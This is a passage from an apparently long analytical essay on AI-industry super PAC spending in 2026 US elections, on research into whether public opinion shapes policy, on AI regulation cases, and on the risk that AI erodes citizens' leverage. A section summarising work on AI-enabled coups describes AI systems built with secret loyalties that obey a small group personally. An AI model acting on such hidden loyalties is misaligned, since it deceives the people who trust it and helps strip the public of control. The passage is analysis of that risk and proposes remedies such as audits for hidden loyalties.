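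This help also gave his opponents an argument. Fortune (2026) reports that in a debate that month, Lasher suggested Bores would be beholden to the big technology companies supporting him. Bores had to explain his support from AI donors even as a different group of AI investors was trying to defeat him.

Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Schlossberg 11%. Bores had faced $8 million of attacks and received $15 million of support. Lasher had endorsements from Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and HR NEWS reports that a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Including that money, outside spending on the two sides was nearly equal, at about $18 million each.

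Nobody can tell whether Bores would have won without the attacks. He lost by four points, a small enough margin for them to have mattered, but many observers thought they helped him by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the attack. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

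### South Carolina and the retreat from close races

Leading the Future's most expensive loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. It supported the Republican senator Darline Graham, who received 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Reported figures for its spending on her range from $4.1 million (NDTV Profit) to $5.2 million (Citation Needed, using FEC data). Earlier in the year, according to Citation Needed, American Mission spent about $374,000 supporting Lindsey Graham for the Senate in the same state, so the network seems to have cared more about the seat than about which candidate held it.

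Carson of Public First said the defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you", but it is weak evidence for that. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a new arm of the network, Building the Future, joined the race in the final weeks as Graham's seat looked increasingly at risk. Donors were helping a candidate who was already struggling, in a year when Republicans were losing all over the country.

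Both networks mostly stayed out of close general elections, so the spending on Graham was an exception. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races by late October, although Leading the Future still had $34 million. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, says the network's own reason was that money does more in primaries, where it can make a candidate better known and influence how that candidate approaches AI policy. Both explanations are plausible, and research on campaigns supports the second.

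### Changing votes

The better-funded candidate wins more than 90% of House races, according to OpenSecrets figures in Fortune (2026). But donors prefer likely winners, so a candidate may have more money because they were already in a strong position. The economist Steven Levitt (1994) reduced this problem by studying House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, since their appeal to voters had presumably changed less than their budgets. He found that an extra $100,000 of spending, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by about a third of a percentage point at most.

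Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail. Their best estimate of its effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. Most voters already favor a party, and a leaflet rarely changes that. Contact can sway voters more in primaries, because all the candidates belong to the same party and voters may know little about any of them.

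Television advertising can have a larger effect, but the effect may not last. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to run advertisements in randomly chosen places and weeks. Support for Perry rose where the advertisements ran, then fell back within about a week. On this evidence, $8 million could well have changed some votes in a crowded Manhattan primary, but $5 million was unlikely to keep a senator in office in a national landslide.

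### Choosing who runs

Money can also affect who runs for office. In 2016 Brazil introduced limits on spending in mayoral elections that were stricter in some towns than in otherwise similar ones. Eric Avis and colleagues found that the stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made it harder for mayors to win re-election. American primaries are very different, but potential candidates there also have to consider what a campaign will cost.

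Helping sympathetic newcomers win primaries in safe seats may be Leading the Future's best investment. The winners can stay in Congress for decades, and supporting them early may be cheaper than winning over hostile incumbents later. Zac Moffatt, one of the network's leaders, told Fox News that he wanted to build "a deep bench of pro-innovation leaders in Congress". The network can also influence elections by deterring people from running if they would face an attack like the one on Bores, an effect that a table of wins and losses doesn't show.

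### Deterring legislators

Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) argued that an interest group can influence a politician by threatening to fund an opponent. If the politician gives way, the group never spends the money, so donation records will understate its power. The threat has to be believable, which is why a group might spend $8 million on one Assembly member. Nearly all of Leading the Future's spending against federal candidates targeted Bores.

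Such a threat is greatest for whoever speaks first. Suppose a network can afford one large attack per election. A legislator who proposes a strict AI law alone can expect to be the target, whereas each of 40 co-sponsors has a one in 40 chance. This may be another reason politicians find it easier to take a position on AI once their colleagues have.

Attack advertising can deter other legislators even if its target wins. If Bores had won by four points, they would still have seen him face months of hostile advertising, and few of them could count on $15 million of help. The industry also needs to deter fewer people than its opponents need to recruit. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so 41 senators can block a bill.

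The evidence that deterrence has worked is suggestive at best. In 2025, the year after Fairshake's victories, 18 Democratic senators voted for a law on stablecoins (digital coins pegged to a currency such as the dollar) that the crypto industry wanted. Some may have feared Fairshake, but others had received its support or thought the industry needed rules. The party strategists' advice to Democrats not to antagonise pro-AI groups is more direct evidence that the threat was having an effect.

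The spending didn't deter every critic of the industry. Colorado's Manny Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, both won seats in the House with Public First's help, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. But many of these campaigns were about data centres, where public anger gave candidates some protection. A better test of deterrence will be who sponsors rules on frontier models in the new Congress. If deterrence works, legislators who expect a difficult primary should be more reluctant to sponsor them than equally concerned colleagues who are about to retire.

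### Whether Public First is a counterweight

Supporters of Public First can argue that it makes legislators less afraid of the industry's threat. Bores had $15 million spent for him and $8 million against him, and the next legislator to write an AI law knows that somebody may pay for a defence. Few groups without money from an AI company could offer as much. Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* reports that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that also wants more regulation, spent $6.5 million in the midterms. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers, had nearly $400,000 in July.

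Critics see Anthropic as another company buying influence over the rules that govern it. Some of Public First's aims would suit Anthropic. Limits on chip exports would hold back its Chinese competitors, and disclosure rules would require little extra work if it already published most of the required information. The opposition to preemption is harder to explain by self-interest, since preemption would usually save an AI company money. The policies could be good even if the motives are mixed, and the same applies to the charge that Anthropic's safety warnings are a form of regulatory capture.

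Public First spent about $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly survived a primary challenge from a progressive. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and promises to regulate it. That makes her an obvious choice for a group that wants stricter rules, but also for a company that wants access to the people writing them, so Public First's choice of candidates doesn't settle which motive is behind its spending.

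The more serious problem is that a legislator who relies on Public First for protection from Leading the Future has a reason not to offend Anthropic, Public First's largest donor. She could safely support rules that Anthropic accepts, but might hesitate to support a law that would stop all companies, including Anthropic, from training more powerful models. Even if the two networks opposed each other in every primary, such a law could still lack well-funded support. Public First could address this concern by naming all its donors and backing a candidate who wants a law that Anthropic opposes.

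## Whether public opinion changes AI policy

Election spending would matter less if legislators followed public opinion anyway. Political scientists define policy responsiveness as the degree to which changes in public opinion cause changes in policy. Causation is hard to establish, since a government may do what most people want for its own reasons or because richer people want the same thing.

### How Gilens and Page separated the public from the affluent

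*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to solve this problem. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy, then checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution, whom they treated as average citizens, and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they used as a proxy for the economic elite. Household income at the 90th percentile was about $146,000 in 2012 dollars.

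They also measured which side organised interests took. For each proposed change they counted the powerful groups and industries in favour (*F*) and against (*O*), giving half weight to any that held only a mild position, and calculated:

net alignment = ln(*F* + 1) − ln(*O* + 1)

Because of the logarithm (ln), each extra group on one side adds less to the score than the one before. The second adds 0.41 and the eleventh adds 0.09.

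Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. They then put all three into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other two constant. The affluent and interest groups still had large effects, with coefficients of 0.76 and 0.56, but the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03. The chance of a policy change being adopted rose from 18% when one in five affluent people supported it to 45% when four in five did. It stayed at about 30% regardless of how many average citizens supported the change.

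Gilens and Page argue that ordinary people often get what they want, but only because better-off people want it too. They also found that the American system resists change of any kind. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Most Americans want new rules for AI, so this resistance works against them.

### Whether average citizens really count for nothing

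The main weakness of this research is that average and affluent Americans nearly always agree. Across the 1,779 questions, their levels of support had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect, so a regression can't easily separate the effects of the two groups' views. Gilens and Page attributed part of the overlap to survey error and corrected the figure to 0.78, but Bashir (2015) showed that even this was too high for their method. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had slightly more than half as much influence as the affluent, then ran a similar analysis on it. In more than a fifth of the trials, the analysis estimated average citizens' influence at roughly zero.

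A simpler approach is to see who wins when the groups disagree. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, used the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of middle-income and rich people agreed on 89.6% of them. On the other 185, the rich won 98 times and the middle won 87, a difference that could easily be chance. Changes that only the rich wanted went through more often (37%) than changes that only the middle wanted (26%). Most of the middle's wins (67 of 87) came from stopping changes that only the rich wanted.

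*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) also criticises Gilens's decision, in earlier work, to look only at policies on which the support of two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. A reader's comment on *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated ...”?* (Gelman, 2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, shows how this choice can mislead researchers about whom politicians follow.

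Suppose a government gives rich and poor people equal weight, so that a bill's chance of passing is the average of the two groups' support. If one bill has the support of 30% of the poor and 70% of the rich, and another has the reverse, both have a 50% chance of passing. The views of the poor count for half in both cases, but anyone who looked only at these two bills would conclude that those views made no difference.

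Enns thinks these data can't show which income group has more influence. When he treated the public as a single group, its support predicted policy about as well as business groups' positions did. That doesn't prove opinion caused the policies, since politicians and lobbyists also try to shape opinion, but it makes the claim of near-zero influence hard to defend.

Gelman asked Enns whether this changed the political conclusion much, since people can believe the rich rule without thinking that everyone else has no influence. Enns replied that many people had taken the claim literally, and that if it were true, there would be nothing the general public could do. They agree that the data don't cover the very rich. The investors who fund Leading the Future are far above the 90th percentile, so neither side's calculations can show how much influence they have.

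Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, had already answered the objection that income groups usually agree. He argued that people who get what they want only when richer people want it too have no power of their own. On AI, though, average and well-paid people do seem to want similar things. In the seven-country experiment described earlier, even well-paid professionals leaned towards safety. The conflict that matters more for AI policy pits the public against AI companies and their investors.

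### What attention adds

The political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that laws in the American states were more likely to match public opinion in those states on issues that attracted more attention. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) found that, on seven prominent health and immigration policies, states were more likely to bring policy into line with opinion when the majority was larger. But even on ten high-profile issues across the 50 states, the economist John Matsusaka found that policy matched the majority's view only 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

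Before 2026, polls on AI policy showed lopsided majorities, but the issue did not get much public attention. Pollsters also tend to ask about policies that are already in the news, so research on whether opinion changes policy is a poor guide to technical questions that hardly any voters have heard of, such as which models a safety law should cover.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. California's legislature passed it by large majorities in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

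Most Californians probably knew little about the bill, so their answers to pollsters depended on how it was described. The AI Policy Institute, which wanted regulation, found majority support, while the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more opposition than support. The technology press covered the bill heavily, but it got very little attention as a voting issue.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047, as did several of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom said that the bill applied only to the largest models and did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His objection was reasonable, because smaller models can also be dangerous, but a law covering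 more models would have met even more resistance.

Capture would explain the veto, but so would Governor Newsom disagreeing with the bill or wanting to protect an industry that pays a large share of his state's taxes. The legislature had heard from the same lobbyists and passed the bill anyway, which suggests that the industry was not in full control. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires less of companies, so supporters of regulation got part of what they wanted.

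### The moratorium that lost by 99 votes to 1

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most of their AI laws. The Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known about the moratorium. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. On 1 July, senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

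Large technology companies had lobbied for the moratorium. Voters opposed it by about three to one when it was explained to them in a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that also opposed it. The Senate therefore did what the public wanted, against the industry's wishes. But few people outside politics were following the AI provision, which the Senate voted on in the early morning during a long session on a large tax and spending bill.

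Other opponents were better organised than the voters. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium, which would have taken away some of their powers. Child-safety campaigners opposed it, and so did musicians, who wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it. Without her support the moratorium was certain to fail, and its remaining supporters gained nothing by voting for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it, so the Senate's opposition was weaker than the 99 votes suggest.

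The vote is good evidence that the industry can lose in Washington, but weaker evidence that voters caused the defeat, because state officials defending their powers would explain the result just as well. The opponents also only had to block a proposal, and blocking proposals accounted for most of the victories of middle-income Americans in the count by Branham and colleagues.

### Executive Order 14365

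In the autumn, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered burdensome, and threatened states with such laws with the loss of some broadband funding. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order put pressure on states but could not block their laws the way the moratorium would have.

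There is no sign that the public had come to support preemption since July. More people were paying attention, partly because two attempts at preemption in Congress had already failed. Investors and several AI companies wanted a single national standard, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, championed the order.

Policy moved away from majority opinion here and towards what much of the industry wanted. It is less certain that the industry caused this, because Trump had long argued that regulation would let China win the AI race. The order did make concessions to public concern. It asked for a federal law that would override state rules except those protecting children and some of those on data centres, two subjects voters were already angry about.

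### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans or housing did not discriminate. Governor Jared Polis signed it but publicly expressed reservations, and in 2025 legislators delayed its start until June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that relies more on telling people when an automated system has influenced a decision about them.

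Americans in general wanted more regulation of AI, but we can't infer from this what Coloradans thought of Colorado's AI law, and most of them had probably never heard of it. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the law for two years, as had employers and other organisations that only use AI and feared the paperwork. Consumer groups as well as businesses negotiated its replacement, but the consumer groups may have accepted it because they expected something worse otherwise.

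The federal government had also put pressure on Colorado by singling out its law in Executive Order 14365 as an example of what was wrong with state regulation. Legislators may therefore have wanted to avoid a lawsuit, or to fix a law that would have been hard to apply. Even so, Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict this combination of a quiet issue, a long lobbying campaign and a weaker law, and this is the American case that looks most like capture.

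### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and a law that came into force in July 2026 postponed most of them until December 2027. For AI built into products such as toys and lifts, they will apply from August 2028.

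Europeans had not asked for the delay. Germans, for example, strongly preferred safety to innovation in the seven-country experiment. But the delay was part of a technical package of changes to digital laws that few people read about. In the summer of 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies had called for a two-year pause, and the American government was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules.

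The Commission had its own good reason for a delay. European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply, and enforcing the duties without them would have caused confusion. That explains some delay, though a government keener on the rules might have chosen a shorter one.

The same law also made the AI Act stricter by banning AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. In early 2026, the public had been outraged that people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. So legislators gave companies more time on a subject that few voters followed, while tightening the rules on one that had made voters furious. This contrast is some of the best evidence that public attention affects policy, because the lawmakers and most of the lobbyists were the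 same in both cases.

### The FRONTIER Act before and after the election

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Federal versions would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, in return, large developers would have had to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and could have been fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety rules.

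Safety groups objected to the second half of the bargain. Brad Carson, a founder of Public First who leads the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Obernolte and Trahan also wrote the FRONTIER Act, introduced that summer. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require independent audits and reports of AI incidents, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk". Like the June draft, it would limit the states, barring them from imposing new duties in some of the areas it covered.

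After the election, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

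The timing is what one would expect if voters had influenced her, since more than half of them told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote. But the pollsters didn't ask about preemption, and far more of Annenberg's respondents wanted the federal government to lead AI regulation than wanted the states to. Many people might have accepted a strong federal law in place of state laws but opposed a moratorium that put nothing in their place.

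Another, less flattering explanation for Trahan's change is that she needed Republicans to pass anything before the election, and from January she won't need them in the House. The political scientists James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson distinguish between politicians changing their positions because they fear voters and voters replacing the politicians. Here voters seem to have replaced the politicians, mostly for reasons other than AI. If they voted Democratic because of prices, corruption and Trump, their effect on AI policy was largely unintended.

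| Case | Attention from voters | What happened to the industry's position | What it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Low | Won the veto, then accepted a milder law | Fits both responsiveness and capture |
| Ten-year moratorium | Low, but high among state officials | Lost | Responsiveness, though states' self-interest explains it as well |
| Executive Order 14365 | Moderate | Won part of what it wanted | Capture, if the industry changed Trump's mind |
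| Colorado's AI Act | Low | Won a weaker law | Capture |
| EU high-risk duties | Low | Won a delay | Capture, with late standards as a rival explanation |
| EU ban on sexual images | High | New bans | Responsiveness |
| FRONTIER Act | High by November | Losing, in a bill that has not passed | Responsiveness, or a change of party control |

None of the cases in the capture column meets Carpenter and Moss's full standard, because nobody has shown that the industry's own action caused the result. The cases for responsiveness have a similar gap. Americans' general views on AI hardly moved between 2024 and 2026, so they can't explain why policy went towards the industry on some occasions and away from it on others. The amount of attention explains more of that variation, as does the presence of other opponents with power of their own, such as governors.

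### What the incoming Congress can do

Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December 2026, Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They promised hearings on AI companies, chip exports, data centres and surveillance. A majority in either chamber can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement, so investigations are the safest prediction for 2027.

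Members of Congress disagree about which committees should handle AI. Several now share the subject, and some Democrats want a single one. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. In November Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the Democratic leadership vote to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer had not said whether he supported a joint committee.

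A dedicated committee could build the expertise that most legislators lack, and its members would find it harder to blame others for inaction. It would also give the industry a smaller group to lobby, and companies could offer its members information, donations and future jobs in return for their goodwill. This danger is real, even if the leaders of existing committees probably object more to protect their own influence than to prevent it.

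More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican. It plans to help write bills and to assess what went wrong in AI incidents. The caucus is an informal group, so it can't send a bill to the floor or compel a company to answer questions.

Passing new laws will be much harder than holding hearings. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if all 56 Democrats agreed, they would still need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every seat filled and everyone voting, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The laws most likely to pass are therefore ones that Trump will sign or that many Republicans want.

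Limits on chip exports to China are a good candidate for an AI policy influenced by public opinion. After a scandal over Nvidia's sales there, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions to the year-end defence bill. Electricity policy is another candidate. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would protect people from higher electricity charges caused by data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. The bill would also change the federal permit process, so a vote for it wasn't necessarily a vote against the industry.

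The more ambitious proposals have little chance of becoming law before the next presidential election. One is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would forbid the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. In August, Ro Khanna avoided Axios's question about Sanders's earlier call to halt such development, but he has since co-sponsored the bill. He also reportedly plans to introduce a bill banning models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place. So at least one likely presidential candidate has decided that supporting such a ban is worth the risk, even if he expects it to fail.

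A compromise on frontier models would probably have to include preemption, because that is what Trump and much of the industry want most. Democrats now have less reason to offer it, because they can write rules in the states while Congress debates. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and will have full control of six more state governments. Without a federal law, the stricter state laws will remain in force unless the states repeal them or the Justice Department persuades a court to strike them down.

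## Whether citizens keep their influence if AI replaces their labour

Members of the new Congress will have to face voters again, which gives them some reason to listen. But several researchers think governments listen to citizens only partly because of elections. Governments also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff public offices, and transformative AI could end that need. Citizens might then lose influence over government as a whole, including its policy on AI.

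### The argument, premise by premise

1. Governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed their work, their taxes and their service as soldiers and officials.
2. AI could supply all of these more cheaply.
3. A government that no longer needed its citizens would lose less by ignoring them, even if it kept holding elections.
4. Citizens who noticed this late would have little power left to reverse it.

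For the first premise, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their people for money and soldiers. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. A state also needs most people to pay taxes willingly, because it can't force everyone all the time. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order.

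Such reluctance mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators still managed to meet and voted martial law down within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Armed drones might have carried out the same orders in full.

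The second premise is a forecast. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have shown that new kinds of work have often made up for the jobs automation destroyed. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may break this pattern by doing the new work too.

The third premise concerns citizens' leverage over their government. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American output for over a century, so a general strike would be ruinous. If that share fell to 5%, a government could wait for the strike to end. People could still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. The results might be too complicated for voters, or even politicians, to judge.

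### Drift, incentives and coups

Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens could lose their influence without anyone wanting it. In their account, a company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Companies that profit from automation then spend some of their profits to influence policy and public opinion, which speeds up the change. Power could eventually pass to AI systems.

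Obvious remedies may make the problem worse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, put more weight on the incentives of people who already have power. They compare a future government funded by AI profits to "rentier" states, which get most of their income from oil or minerals. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a government that no longer needed educated workers would have less reason to fund schools. A country that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay for a basic income might also fall behind countries that didn't.

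Drago and Laine expect people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces labour to keep a permanent advantage. But David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats mostly missed out on the wealth created by the industrial revolution, even though they had owned the land and had the political connections before it. Today's investors could lose their position in the same way, so owning shares may not protect ordinary people either.

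In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could deliberately seize power. Its leaders could deploy AI systems that obey them personally, build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust, or keep the most powerful systems to themselves. In each case, they would no longer need the soldiers, officials and engineers who might otherwise stop them.

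A coup could therefore happen while most people still had jobs, because AI would have to replace only the few thousand people whose cooperation the plotters needed. The remedies are also more specific than those for gradual disempowerment. Davidson and colleagues want rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits of those systems for hidden loyalties, and access to powerful systems shared among several independent groups so that none has a monopoly.

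### What oil states show

In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Critics reply that another factor, such as a country's history, might explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. Ross (2015) says a large body of evidence contradicts this objection but acknowledges that nearly all the research is observational, which makes such disputes hard to settle.

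Other researchers have found no such effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods, some starting in the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?*, a post on an anti-corruption blog, discusses a 2009 paper in which Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad question whether resource wealth consistently affects the quality of institutions.

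Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over profits that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, the harm depends on whether the government gets the money. Most countries have no leading AI company, so they are closer to an oil producer before the 1970s.

Even governments that tax AI profits may not get a windfall. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union. In its model, automation increases tax receipts by less than it increases output, because income moves from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly. A government in that position would still need its citizens' taxes, and public services might get worse because it was short of money, even if it cared as much about voters as before.

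Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining provides about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. They would take a rise in the corporate tax share towards these levels as a sign that the curse was taking hold. But Norway and Congo have similar figures on this measure, even though their citizens' living standards are very different.

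Norway was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil, and it put much of the money in a fund that invests abroad. Its citizens haven't become passive. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* reports that voters have grown more critical of the government for spending too little of the oil wealth. Norway may also be less exceptional than it seems. A 2019 study cited by Drago and Laine found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

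Autocracies also differ in how well they provide for their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Yet deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, therefore wrongly includes Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt. But Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance could remove that fear.

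This research is better evidence about autocracies than about democracies. It suggests that AI income could help existing dictators stay in power, but gives little reason to expect a country like Norway to become a dictatorship. However, comparing AI to oil may understate the danger. Oil income can replace only taxes, and Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources. Norway also depends on human soldiers, judges and civil servants, and no country has yet functioned without any of them.

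### Rights without economic power

Governments' need for labour does not by itself explain why some people have more rights than others, because being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved people but got their labour by force. The Black Death made workers scarce across Europe in the fourteenth century. Serfdom then declined in the west, but lords in much of the east later tightened it.

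Some people have also gained political influence without becoming more useful to the economy. In the 1990s many less-educated Brazilians made mistakes on complicated paper ballots, so their votes didn't count. Thomas Fujiwara found that many more of their votes counted once electronic machines made voting easier. These voters were as poor as before, but politicians had more reason to please them. State governments spent more on health care, and less-educated mothers had fewer underweight babies.

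India gave all adults the vote for its first general election, in 1951–52, when most of them were poor and couldn't read. That also counts against the first premise, but less clearly, because the independence movement had already shown how much trouble these people could cause by refusing to cooperate. Retired people are a more familiar example, since they do little paid work but vote in large numbers, and politicians are careful not to offend them.

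These cases show that votes have power of their own, but only in countries where losing politicians have to leave office. If a Brazilian governor had refused to go, he would have needed officials and police to obey him. Poor voters could rely on the power of those officials and police to refuse. The Brazilian evidence therefore cannot show what would happen if nearly everyone lost that power, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear.

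Historians and economists also disagree about why democracy spread. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that industry gave citizens unusual leverage by gathering workers in cities, where they could organise and strike. It concedes, however, that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. An earlier essay, *Is democracy a fad?*, predicts that democracy will probably recede over the next few centuries. It claims that widespread automation would undo the economic conditions for democracy only if certain popular theories are correct.

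### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. Their account includes many feedback effects that speed up the loss of influence but none that slow it. He expects people who lose work or autonomy to organise against AI, and people whose living depends on the industry to defend it. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

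The campaigns against data centres support part of this objection, since Americans organised in hundreds of places well before AI had replaced most workers. But Jedlička's own historical examples are less encouraging. He acknowledges that the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, had little lasting effect. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, which worked because the studios still needed them. Resistance might prevent gradual disempowerment if it starts early, but people might have no leverage left once AI has replaced their labour.

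*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections may continue, but they question how much voting would achieve. The reply assumes that voting would still be effective, which is the point in dispute.

Jedlička and *How to Count AIs* offer conceptual arguments, and nobody has yet tested the theory directly.

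### Acting while labour still matters

If citizens' leverage will fall, it makes sense for them to use it first. *Position* argues on these grounds that a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, must pass before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The most valuable early measures would be those that later governments couldn't easily undo, such as a publicly owned investment fund or a constitutional rule that people must keep control of the police and army.

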